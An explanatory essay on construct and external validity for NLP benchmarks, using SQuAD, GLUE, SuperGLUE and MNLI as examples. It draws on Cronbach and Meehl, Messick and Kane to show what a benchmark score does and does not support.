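# Construct validity and external validity of NLP benchmarks: what a score on a language task supports

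## Benchmarks, scores and the two kinds of validity

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. NLP researchers compare systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, and each item is a question or example with its accepted answer. The score summarizes how often a system gave the accepted answer, or how close it came. People who quote scores usually want to claim more than this, for instance that a system can read or that it will do good work on a company's documents.

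A construct is the ability or property that the makers of a test want to measure, such as reading comprehension. Nobody can observe reading comprehension directly, so test makers operationalise it by choosing a concrete task and a scoring rule to stand for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct that people say it measures. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for items, texts, users and settings outside the test. Both terms come from psychology and educational research. The examples here are SQuAD and GLUE, two of the most widely used benchmarks of the late 2010s.

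### The making and scoring of SQuAD

In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset as a test of reading comprehension, which they described as "the ability to read text and then answer questions about it". They drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia, judged by the links between articles, and split them into 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answered each one. Every accepted answer in SQuAD is such a stretch, called a span, partly because a program can check a span more easily than a free-form answer.

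The result was 107,785 questions. (Version 1.1, which most later work used, has 107,702.) The team assigned 80% of the articles to a training set, from which systems learn, and split the rest between a development set and a test set.

The workers could see the paragraph while they wrote their questions. The interface reminded them to use their own words, and the team disabled copy and paste, but workers still knew the answer before asking the question and had little reason to ask about something the paragraph didn't contain. People who type questions into a search engine usually don't know the answer and haven't seen the text that contains it.

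SQuAD has two scoring rules, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to an accepted one. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Take a paragraph in which precipitation "falls under gravity", with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the accepted answer "gravity". Suppose that a system returns "falls under gravity". Its exact match is 0. For F1 there are two fractions to work out. Precision is the share of the system's words that occur in the accepted answer, here one word in three, or 1/3. Recall is the share of the accepted answer's words that the system returned, here one in one, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

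F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

The team had additional workers answer each question in the development and test sets, so each question has at least three accepted answers. A system's score on a question is its highest F1 against any of them, and the reported score is the average over all questions. This average doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A system could reach an F1 of 80 by answering four-fifths of the questions perfectly and getting the rest entirely wrong, or by finding the right place nearly every time but selecting a few words too many.

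By 2018 some systems had passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) pointed out in *Know What You Don't Know* that every question was guaranteed to have an answer in the paragraph, so a system could "select the span that seems most related to the question" without checking whether the text supported it. They therefore did not take the scores to mean that the systems could read. To address the problem, they built SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these too, with instructions to stay on the paragraph's subject and to make sure that it contained a plausible answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" On these unanswerable questions, a system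 earns 1 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else.

The best of the three systems that the team trained on the new version scored 66.3 F1, while the same design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. The 66.3 should be compared with 48.9, the score a program would get by declining every question, because almost half of the test questions have no answer. Some of the new questions are also mislabeled. The team checked 100 of the questions meant to be unanswerable by hand and found that the paragraph answered seven of them.

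### GLUE, natural language inference and SuperGLUE

SQuAD tests systems on one task and one kind of text. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) created *GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, to encourage systems that could handle many tasks and kinds of text. It has nine English tasks. They took all nine from existing datasets and converted the format of some.

| Task | What the system decides | Source of the text | Test items |
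|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a string of words is a grammatical sentence | books and articles on linguistics | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence is positive or negative | film reviews | 1,800 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | online news | 1,700 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | the website Quora | 391,000 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | headlines, captions and others | 1,400 |
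| MNLI | whether one sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open another | ten genres | 20,000 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | SQuAD | 5,400 |
| RTE | whether one sentence entails another | news and Wikipedia | 3,000 |
| WNLI | whether a sentence entails a version of itself with a noun in place of the pronoun | fiction | 146 |

The GLUE score is the average of nine task scores. Each task counts equally regardless of size, so one WNLI item moves the average about as much as 137 MNLI items. Wang and colleagues deliberately included several tasks with very little training data (WNLI has 634 training examples), expecting that systems would have to apply what they had learned elsewhere. Their goal was "to spur development of generalizable NLU systems", where NLU stands for natural language understanding. That is a goal for a research field, and it doesn't imply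 that a system with a high average understands language in general, though a reader might take the benchmark's name that way.

Four of the nine tasks are forms of natural language inference (NLI), in which a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open another, the hypothesis. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the largest of them, MNLI. In one MNLI example, the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" is labelled as entailing that the controller "got" a third transmission from American 11. The premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" is labelled as contradicting "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is paired with the hypothesis that the speaker enjoys cheese too much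 to give up dairy. The label is neutral, although one of the four workers who checked that pair chose entailment.

Williams and colleagues made about 433,000 pairs by taking premises from existing texts and asking crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. Four more workers labelled each development and test pair, and the majority label became the accepted answer. The case for using NLI to test understanding is that the format is very simple, but the judgement can depend on almost anything in the language, such as tense, quantity, what a pronoun refers to or what somebody believes. A system that got all of it right would therefore have to get the meanings right. This argument doesn't rule out a high score achieved in some other way.

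Wang and colleagues also supplied a diagnostic set of 1,100 NLI examples, which they built by hand to test particular features of language. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second sentence does not entail the first. They offered the set "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool". Since NLI is an artificial task with no natural population of sentence pairs to sample from, they did not expect results on the set to reflect performance in applications.

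GLUE remained a hard test for little more than a year. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that by early July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4 on GLUE, against 87.1 for people without special training. Systems were still far behind on the diagnostic set, the same research group's closer test of the same ability. They had reached 0.42 where people scored 0.80, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection.

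SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. Its developers put out a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals and looked for tasks that systems of the time could not solve but most college-educated English speakers could. The final eight include RTE and a reworked WNLI, the two hardest tasks in GLUE. The others are a second NLI task, a test of cause and effect, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, and three kinds of question answering. The questions in one of these, BoolQ, come from people who typed them into Google without having the paragraph in view. As in GLUE, the score is a plain average over tasks.

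Systems also passed the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0 long ago, and none of these tests now distinguishes one strong system from another. They are still useful cases to study because researchers have had years to examine them in detail.

### Where the two kinds of validity come from

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a publisher should find out about a psychological test before releasing it. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They observed that validation is fairly straightforward for some purposes. An employer who uses a test with blocks to pick workers can compare the scores with how the workers later perform, and doesn't need to be interested in the block task itself. If a test samples a defined body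 of material, one can check the sampling. Construct validity is for cases where no outcome or list of material adequately defines the quality being tested, and reading comprehension seems to be one of them.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the point with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating does not need to interpret the scores. Once the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead, and more evidence becomes relevant. X might correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims. That pattern would favour anxiety over ambition, though no single correlation would settle the question.

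Benchmark scores work the same way. "The system scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1" records a result that can be checked by running the test again. "The system has good reading comprehension" is one interpretation of that result, and there are competing ones. Applying the idea of a construct to software is awkward because Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people. A set of questions may separate good human readers from poor ones because certain abilities tend to occur together in people, and researchers have to show that those abilities also occur together in software.

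External validity comes instead from the design of experiments. Campbell distinguished it from internal validity in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley (1963) developed the distinction in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, which they wrote for people who run experiments on teaching. If a school tries a new textbook and marks go up, internal validity concerns whether the textbook made the difference in that instance, rather than, for example, the pupils being a few months older. External validity concerns the populations, settings and measures to which the effect generalises. Campbell and Stanley thought internal validity indispensable to an experiment, and warned that the question of external validity is "never completely answerable".

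Cook and Campbell (1979), in *Quasi-experimentation*, brought the two traditions together and judged each research design by four kinds of validity. For the textbook experiment they would come out roughly as follows:

- Statistical conclusion validity: did marks and use of the textbook really vary together, or is the difference noise?
- Internal validity: did the textbook cause the rise?
- Construct validity: are the marks a measure of what the school calls knowledge of history, and is "the new textbook" the right name for what the pupils got?
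- External validity: would the rise occur with other pupils, in other schools, at other times?

In *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) kept the four types of validity and stressed that validity is a property of inferences, not of methods or tests themselves. Writers about benchmarks often overlook this. Calling SQuAD valid or invalid is incomplete without specifying the inference drawn from its scores. The same score can be good evidence that one system finds answers in Wikipedia paragraphs better than another, but poor evidence that either system understands the answers it finds.

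In this tradition external validity is always about whether a cause has the same effect elsewhere. In NLP the term also covers whether a plain score, with no experiment behind it, holds elsewhere. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 surveys of evaluation problems in machine learning, divides the problems into internal and external ones only. It includes under external validity the link between a benchmark and the broader task it is meant to represent, which is much of what Cronbach and Meehl would have called construct validity. Readers of a machine-learning paper may therefore need to check whether "external validity" refers to a result holding elsewhere or to a benchmark representing the broader task.

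### Too little of the construct, or too much of something else

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two main ways a test can fail to measure its construct, and held that both affect every assessment to some extent. SQuAD has clear examples of each.

Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of the construct. For example, a competent reader notices when a text does not answer a question, but SQuAD 1.1 has practically no questions that test this ability, so a system could lack it without lowering its score. SQuAD 2.0 filled this gap but left others. An accepted answer still has to be a span of one paragraph, which excludes questions that call for a summary or a judgement about the whole article. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 of the original questions and found that only 13.6% required combining information from more than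 one sentence.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that has nothing to do with the construct. In SQuAD, one source is how much text an answer includes. To one question, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Both had evidently understood the passage, but if one is the accepted answer and a system gives the other, exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.67. When the SQuAD team scored people's answers against one another, exact match was 77.0 and F1 was 86.8, and the team attributed the mismatches mostly to extra phrases like this one. A system trained on tens of thousands of SQuAD answers can learn how much text crowdworkers tend to highlight, while a person who has never seen those answers will lose marks despite reading just as well.

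Messick called this problem irrelevant difficulty and paired it with irrelevant easiness, where stray clues in the items let some test takers answer correctly without the ability the test is named for. In NLP, a regularity in the items that provides such a clue is usually called a shortcut.

### A score that replicates and still misleads

A result that recurs on new items must reflect something real, but perhaps not the thing the benchmark is named for. Shadish and colleagues open their account of validity with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to slight cues from the questioner about when to start and stop. Testing Hans on new sums would not have revealed this as long as the questioner kept giving the cues.

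MNLI shows how the same thing could happen with text. Williams and colleagues kept five of their ten genres out of the training data to test systems on unfamiliar kinds of English. Their best model trained only on MNLI scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones, compared with about 36% for always giving the most common label. The model's accuracy on unfamiliar genres is a very good result for external validity across genres.

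Workers wrote the hypotheses in the corpus, and their wording may give away the labels. Williams and colleagues printed six random examples, two of them contradictions, and both contradictory hypotheses contain a negation ("I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later"; "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all"). So does one of the three neutral hypotheses, and six pairs are too few to establish a pattern. But a worker who has to write a definitely false sentence quickly may well use "not" or "no one". If many did, a program could ignore the premise, answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contained a negation, and do better than chance. It would do about equally well on government reports and on face-to-face conversations that it had never trained on, because workers in every genre had to write the same three kinds of sentence. Its score would also hold up on another 20,000 pairs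 collected the same way, but would not show whether the program could tell what follows from a sentence. By the time GLUE appeared, several groups had found exploitable cues in crowdsourced data.

The two accuracies don't show how much of the 72% came from cues like this, since a model that compared meanings and a model that counted negations could each have produced two nearly equal scores. SQuAD's steadiness is not much help either. Liao and colleagues reported that years of reusing popular test sets, including SQuAD's, had caused little or no overfitting, meaning that systems had not become tuned to those particular test items at the expense of similar new ones. That is reassuring about new items of the same kind, but a shortcut that runs through the whole dataset would work on those items too.

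Researchers can also be right about the construct and wrong about how far the result extends, as Shadish and colleagues noted of experiments. A system might read encyclopedia paragraphs, by whatever definition of reading one chooses, and still do badly with hospital notes or with questions from people who don't know what the document contains.

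## Stating the claim and the steps between it and the score

Anyone who uses a score, such as 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, to support a claim should first write out the full claim, naming the system, the ability or job, the kinds of text and question, and any decision that will depend on it. The writer can then list what would have to be true for the score to support the claim. Many overstatements become clear at this point, before anyone runs a new experiment, because the list includes an assumption that nobody has checked.

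In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, the measurement specialist Michael Kane (1990) complained that testers could find plenty of guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence but much less on which kinds a particular case needed. He suggested that testers choose evidence to fit the proposed interpretation of the score. The tester sets out the interpretation as steps from the test performance to the conclusion, writes down what each step assumes, and only then looks for evidence. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, explained that a more ambitious interpretation needs more support.

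A driving test has all four kinds of step. The examiner turns what the candidate does at each junction into marks (scoring). The marks from one route stand for the marks the candidate would have got on similar routes (generalisation). They also stand for how the candidate will drive alone, at night or with friends in the back (extrapolation). Finally, the authority issues a licence (decision). A step can fail even if the ones before it hold. If the examiner marks accurately but the route is unusually quiet, scoring holds but generalisation may fail.

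*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, advises testers to concentrate on the most questionable assumptions in the chain. Benchmark evaluators may be tempted to collect the easiest evidence instead, which is usually another run on more items of the same kind. Such a run can test generalisation but none of the later steps.

### Five claims from one SQuAD score

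School testers already rank claims by how far they go beyond the test. For school science tests, NCIEA's *Recommendations to Support the Validity of Claims in NGSS Assessment (Part 2)* proposes tiers of claims that follow Kane's steps, and warns that some claims, "perhaps most", need evidence that no single test form can provide. We can rank claims based on the 85.8 in the same way.

| Claim | Step | What the step assumes | Evidence that would test it |
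|---|---|---|---|
| It matched the accepted spans on this test | Scoring | The team ran the test properly, and a match means a correct answer | A second run; a check by hand of answers that scored high and low |
| It would do so on similar Wikipedia questions | Generalisation | The test questions are typical and numerous enough, and the system did not meet them in training | The sampling plan; a fresh set of questions; a search of the training data |
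| It answers questions about texts | Extrapolation | Success does not depend on Wikipedia's prose, on who asks, or on every answer being a span | Tests with other texts, other askers and unanswerable questions |
| It understands what it reads | Extrapolation to a construct | The right answers come from understanding and not from some easier route | Items with parts removed or changed; scores on other tests; study of how the system gets its answers |
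| It can replace a human reader | Decision | The job consists of what the system does well, and its mistakes cost no more than a person's | A trial on the job, with human readers for comparison |

The claim about matching spans does little more than record the result. It becomes slightly stronger if a writer changes "matched the accepted spans" to "answered correctly", because F1 counts shared words and ignores meaning. If the accepted answer is "Treaty of Paris" and a system returns "Treaty of Versailles", precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. A system gets the same F1 for returning "movement of the monsoon trough" when the accepted answer is "monsoon trough", but only the treaty answer is wrong.

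The SQuAD team drew articles at random and kept whole articles out of the training set, which provides much of the support for generalising from the score to similar Wikipedia questions. "Similar" here means questions that paid workers would write, with the paragraph in front of them, about prominent articles in English Wikipedia. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's steps for people who train with simulations, lists sampling strategy and sample size among the evidence for generalisation. SQuAD's test set has thousands of questions, but they come from only about fifty articles, and the questions on one article may well be easy or hard together. If so, the score is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent questions.

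The claim "it answers questions about texts" leaves out the words "similar" and "Wikipedia", which removes most of its support. It is too broad for a system built for SQuAD 1.1, because such a system returns a span even when the text contains no answer. A writer could narrow the claim to "it finds the answer in a text that contains one", but this would still need evidence from other kinds of text and from people who ask questions without having seen the text.

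A writer who says a system "understands" is explaining what it does rather than describing it. More right answers can't confirm that explanation by themselves, because a shortcut could also produce them. Researchers have to find cases where understanding and the shortcut would lead to different answers.

Replacing a human reader has the largest consequences of the five, but it doesn't follow from understanding alone, or require it. An insurer that wants dates and sums extracted from claim forms can test the system on those forms without asking whether it understands them. A system that did understand them might be too slow, or might make its rare mistakes on the forms where they cost the most. The decision to replace a reader also needs a comparison. A school that holds back children with low scores on a readiness test has to show that the extra year helps them, not just that low scorers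 tend to struggle in class. The insurer likewise has to compare the system with its present staff, including the work they do outside their job description, such as noticing forged signatures.

### Three accounts of what makes a measure valid

Kane's steps help a writer find the assumption behind the claim "it understands what it reads", but measurement researchers disagree about what would make that assumption true.

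For Cronbach and Meehl, making clear what something is means setting out "the laws in which it occurs". They called an interlocking system of such laws a nomological network. The laws can connect observations with each other, constructs with observations, or constructs with one another. A construct is scientifically admissible only if at least some of the laws in its network involve observations.

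They used temperature as a comparison. People began with the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. A column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of that feeling, but it roughly agreed with it, different observers read it alike, and it made other regularities, such as the melting points of materials, more orderly. Later the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. By then touch, the original standard, mattered little. No single procedure measures the temperature of both the sun and the gas in a room, but physicists speak of temperature in both cases because their theory ties both to one quantity. On this account, a reading test is valid to the extent that its scores behave as a good theory of reading predicts.

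Messick and Kane asked whether evidence and argument justify a particular interpretation or use of a score. Messick also considered the ethical consequences of using the score.

In 2004 Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden gave a much shorter definition in *The concept of validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A thermometer is valid because a warmer room makes the mercury rise. Correlation alone is not enough. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes up with vocabulary because both increase with age, but a larger vocabulary doesn't cause larger feet, so shoe size is not a valid measure of vocabulary. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to validate a test by studying the process that produces its scores, whereas Cronbach and Meehl had looked mainly at how scores relate to other measures.

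### Freiesleben's case for networks, and two replies

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argued that the network account suits large language models (LLMs) better than the other two. The objection to the causal account is that it's unclear what it would mean for an LLM to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but not for reasoning as a whole.

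A strict causal theorist could conclude that benchmarks don't measure the capabilities of LLMs at all. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, since people need capability words to describe and predict what the models do. A looser causal theorist could say that the capability is the behaviour itself. But success on one set of problems doesn't cause success on another, so this view leaves only a pattern of associations, which is what a network describes.

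The complaint about Messick and Kane is that they tell a writer to justify an interpretation but give little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben adds that Kane, too, accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network. Networks should also be easier to fill in for models than for people, because researchers can readily run one model on more and more benchmarks, while psychologists struggle to get the same volunteers to take tests of many different constructs.

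Borsboom and colleagues wrote long before LLMs, but their objection that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size" (quoted by Freiesleben) has some force for LLMs too. Scores on almost any two benchmarks may rise together across a set of models because some models are larger and better trained than others, which would make a positive correlation between a reasoning score and a memory score weak evidence about what either test measures. Such a correlation also describes how models differ from one another, while "this model can reason" is a claim about one model. In one respect, LLMs are better subjects for causal research than people are, since a researcher can switch off part of a model and see which answers change.

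Freiesleben answers part of this. If an ability causes the scores, it will also produce the expected correlations, so a test that lacks them is suspect. That seems right, but it makes fitting the network necessary for a good measure, not sufficient, because a set of benchmarks that had all leaked into the training data might also show the expected correlations.

The best reply in defense of Kane's approach is practical. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the term "construct validity" is everywhere in psychology, but few researchers test their measures against a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. If psychologists have mostly not done this in seventy years, people who write about LLMs can't reasonably wait for it. They can apply Kane's steps to a single sentence today. Freiesleben allows that the accounts can complement each other, and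 it seems sensible for someone reporting a score to combine them, starting with Kane's steps because every claim has them. A network becomes necessary when the claim names an ability, and the causal question stays open until someone has studied how the system gets its answers.

### Before writing "the model can reason"

Suppose that a model gets 90% on a benchmark of logic puzzles and a journalist wants to write that it can reason.

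A journalist who accepted the network account would first have to say which network gives "reasoning" its meaning. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human mental abilities. It treats reasoning as one of several broad abilities, alongside working memory and processing speed, and as made up of narrower tasks: continuing a sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?), working through syllogisms, and planning several moves ahead. Logic puzzles alone would therefore not be enough to measure reasoning. Each task needs its own benchmark, and two independently built benchmarks for the same task should agree. A weighted average of the task scores then serves as the reasoning score, and researchers check across many models whether it relates to other abilities as the theory predicts.

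Theories of human cognition may not apply to LLMs. Some studies suggest that LLMs can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory would not predict. Researchers then have to question either the benchmarks or the theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their developers have only begun to validate them properly. But the theory describes people and may need to change for LLMs, which would also change what "reasoning" means.

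Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. So the journalist could write, at most, that the model reasons as a particular theory defines the word.

Following Kane, the journalist would consider how readers will use the sentence. If they will take it to mean that the model can check the logic of a contract, the journalist needs evidence that success on puzzles carries over to contracts, and evidence about what happens when the model gets a contract wrong. Without that evidence, the journalist can say only that the model solved nine in ten logic puzzles of a certain kind.

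On the causal account, even good results with contracts would not settle whether the model reasons. Researchers would have to identify a process in the model that deserves to be called reasoning and show that the scores rise and fall because of it. For instance, they might suppress the process and find that the model then fails the puzzles but still recalls facts. It is much easier to change one premise of a familiar puzzle and see whether the answer changes as logic requires, but this shows only that something in the model responds to the premise.

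### Fitting the evidence to the claim

Few claims need all of this work. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) offer a way to decide how much a given claim needs. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct. "The system answers questions from a linear algebra textbook accurately" is about a criterion, and "the system has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning" is about a construct. Good results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems are reasonable evidence for the textbook claim and much weaker evidence for the reasoning claim. The next question is whether the test measured what the claim is about. If it didn't, the writer has to say whether the score predicts that directly or only through a construct.

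Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They confined themselves to the evidence in the paper that introduced it and tried out claims of increasing breadth:

- The system can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind. What matters is whether the questions cover the three sciences properly and whether the result would hold with other questions and formats. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which is encouraging, but some topics may be missing.
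- The system can answer scientific questions in general. The writer now needs evidence that GPQA scores go with results on something else, such as real graduate examinations, and the paper had none.
- The system has a general ability to reason. Scores should agree with other tests of reasoning, and the test should separate reasoning from knowing the subject. GPQA's makers let non-experts use Google, which goes some way towards that separation, though the time limit complicates the comparison.

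Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a score which fails to support the broadest claim may still be good evidence for a narrower one. They also argue that the standard of proof should depend on the possible harm. A claim about reasoning in medical triage needs strict conditions and independent replication, while a claim about puzzle games can meet a lower standard.

A claim about similar Wikipedia questions, then, depends mainly on how SQuAD's questions were sampled. The insurer needs to know whether SQuAD scores predict accuracy on claim forms, or it can skip SQuAD and test the model on the forms. The line between criterion and construct is not entirely firm, however, because "answers questions about texts" can be measured directly only once people agree on which texts and questions count.

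### Can any dataset measure general language understanding?

Some critics think no benchmark can support the broadest claims. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues compared GLUE and similar benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that is supposed to hold everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

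They argued that any dataset is finite and comes from particular people at a particular time, whereas a claim to general understanding has no such limits. GLUE and SuperGLUE's creators chose among tasks that colleagues found interesting, considering licences, formats and how much room systems had to improve, rather than deriving the tasks from a theory of understanding. The tasks are all in English and leave out pragmatics, which concerns what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. They also mix knowledge of the language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which is unlimited. No text-only task can thoroughly test whether a system grasps what the other person in a conversation has in mind.

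Raji and colleagues accepted that GLUE can show a system doing well across the tasks it contains. They objected to inferring general ability from such results. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft called it "an important milestone toward general AI" when its DeBERTa model passed the human score on SuperGLUE. Raji and colleagues thought that adding more datasets would not justify the inference. They wanted researchers to keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and to study broader abilities in other ways, such as specially designed test items, audits and error analysis.

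A finite test can support a general claim. Every school examination is finite, and teachers still learn something general from it. A few thousand items can be good evidence about millions if they are drawn at random from a defined population. "Language understanding" has no defined population of uses to draw from, so random sampling cannot support a claim about it. Another approach is to collect many different partial measures and consider what could explain all the results together.

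Cronbach and Meehl explained why successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour carry more weight than predictions about similar ones. Each relies on a largely separate part of the theory, and a rival explanation that covers them all becomes hard to find. One of their examples was a personality questionnaire scale that psychologists had built to identify patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores also appeared among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. None of these groups defines the trait, but a clinician who knew the scale would have guessed that each would score high, and the results together support an interpretation that no single result could.

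So finite tests could in principle support a claim to general understanding, but GLUE supports it only weakly because its tasks are too similar. Four of the nine are forms of NLI, and all nine require a label or a number in response to written English. Crowdworkers wrote both the hypotheses in MNLI and the SQuAD questions used in QNLI, so a system might succeed on both partly by picking up on crowdworkers' writing habits. A better collection would include conversation, other languages, and tasks where a misunderstanding has visible results, and researchers would predict before testing what a system that understood should get right.

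An average over tasks is also the wrong summary for an argument from many partial measures to understanding, because that argument depends on the pattern of results. Scores of 100 and 60 have the same average as two scores of 80, although the 60 may be the most informative of the four. The GLUE average also leaves out the diagnostic set, on which systems were still far behind people when the best system passed the human average. Anyone making the argument would have had to explain that gap.

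## Examining the definition, the items and the scoring

Anyone can start checking a claim with the paper that introduced the benchmark and the file of items. The paper should explain what its authors meant to measure, how they collected the items and how they scored the answers. Reading a hundred random items gives a fair idea of whether that explanation is accurate. These checks mainly concern the scoring step in Kane's chain and content validity, which is the degree to which the items cover the important parts of the construct. They are worth doing early, because there is little point in testing whether a result generalises if many of the accepted answers are wrong.

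### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how much of this information the papers supply. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and NLP conferences, none later than 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen out articles that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. A team of 29 experts then excluded 77 more and answered a fixed set of questions about each of the remaining 445.

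The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability or property that the authors wanted to measure. They considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, because people use the same word, such as "harmlessness", in different ways or have no clear definition of it. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, but the standard was low, and authors could meet it by suggesting that their design captured what users want better than earlier designs did.

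These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions. The scale corrects for chance:

agreement = (Pₒ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Pₒ is the share of papers on which the two reviewers gave the same answer, and k is the number of possible answers. The statistic is about 0 when reviewers guess and 1 when they agree on every paper. On the yes-or-no question of whether a paper defined its construct, the reviewers agreed on 53.7% of papers, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which gives a value of 0.07. The value was 0.32 for whether a definition was contested and about 0.3 for whether a paper assessed validity. The review's appendix also counts 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, which would put the contested share a little above half instead of a little below.

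The safest reading is that most papers offer something like a definition and about half of those definitions are open to dispute. Agreement between the experts was low, and if two experts who have read a paper can't agree on whether it contains a definition, someone who sees only the score is unlikely to know what the score means. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and it relies on one main reader for most papers.

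### Definitions that readers may not share

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) asked 46 NLP practitioners, 32 of them academic researchers, to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defines eight common tasks. Natural language inference (NLI) and sentiment analysis were among the least clear, with ratings from 2 to 6. Machine translation and coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same thing) were rated higher. This matters for GLUE because five of its nine tasks are NLI or sentiment analysis.

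Subramonian and colleagues distinguish disagreements about what a task is from disagreements about how a benchmark implements it. MNLI reflects a disagreement about the task, since Williams and colleagues built it partly because they thought NLI should involve many genres, while the sentences in its predecessor, SNLI, came from one. For machine translation, the practitioners Subramonian and colleagues surveyed thought the task fairly clear but had a low opinion of the scoring methods. An auditor needs to know which kind of problem a benchmark has, since better items won't satisfy a reader who means something else by "sentiment". The survey was small, though, and it collected impressions of clarity rather than comparing the practitioners' actual definitions, which might differ more or less than they suppose.

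For a closer look at a single benchmark, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted a method from educational testing called evidence-centred design. Their worksheet has 20 questions. It begins with who should use the benchmark and for what, and then covers five parts of the design:

- the capabilities that the makers want to measure
- the pool of items
- the preparation of each system, for instance by further training or by a prompt with examples
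- the choice of items from the pool
- the scoring of each answer and the combination of the scores

For each part, the person filling in the worksheet records what the makers did, why they did it, and what evidence they had that it worked. Recording these separately is useful because readers can easily mistake a long, careful description of a dataset for a justification of it.

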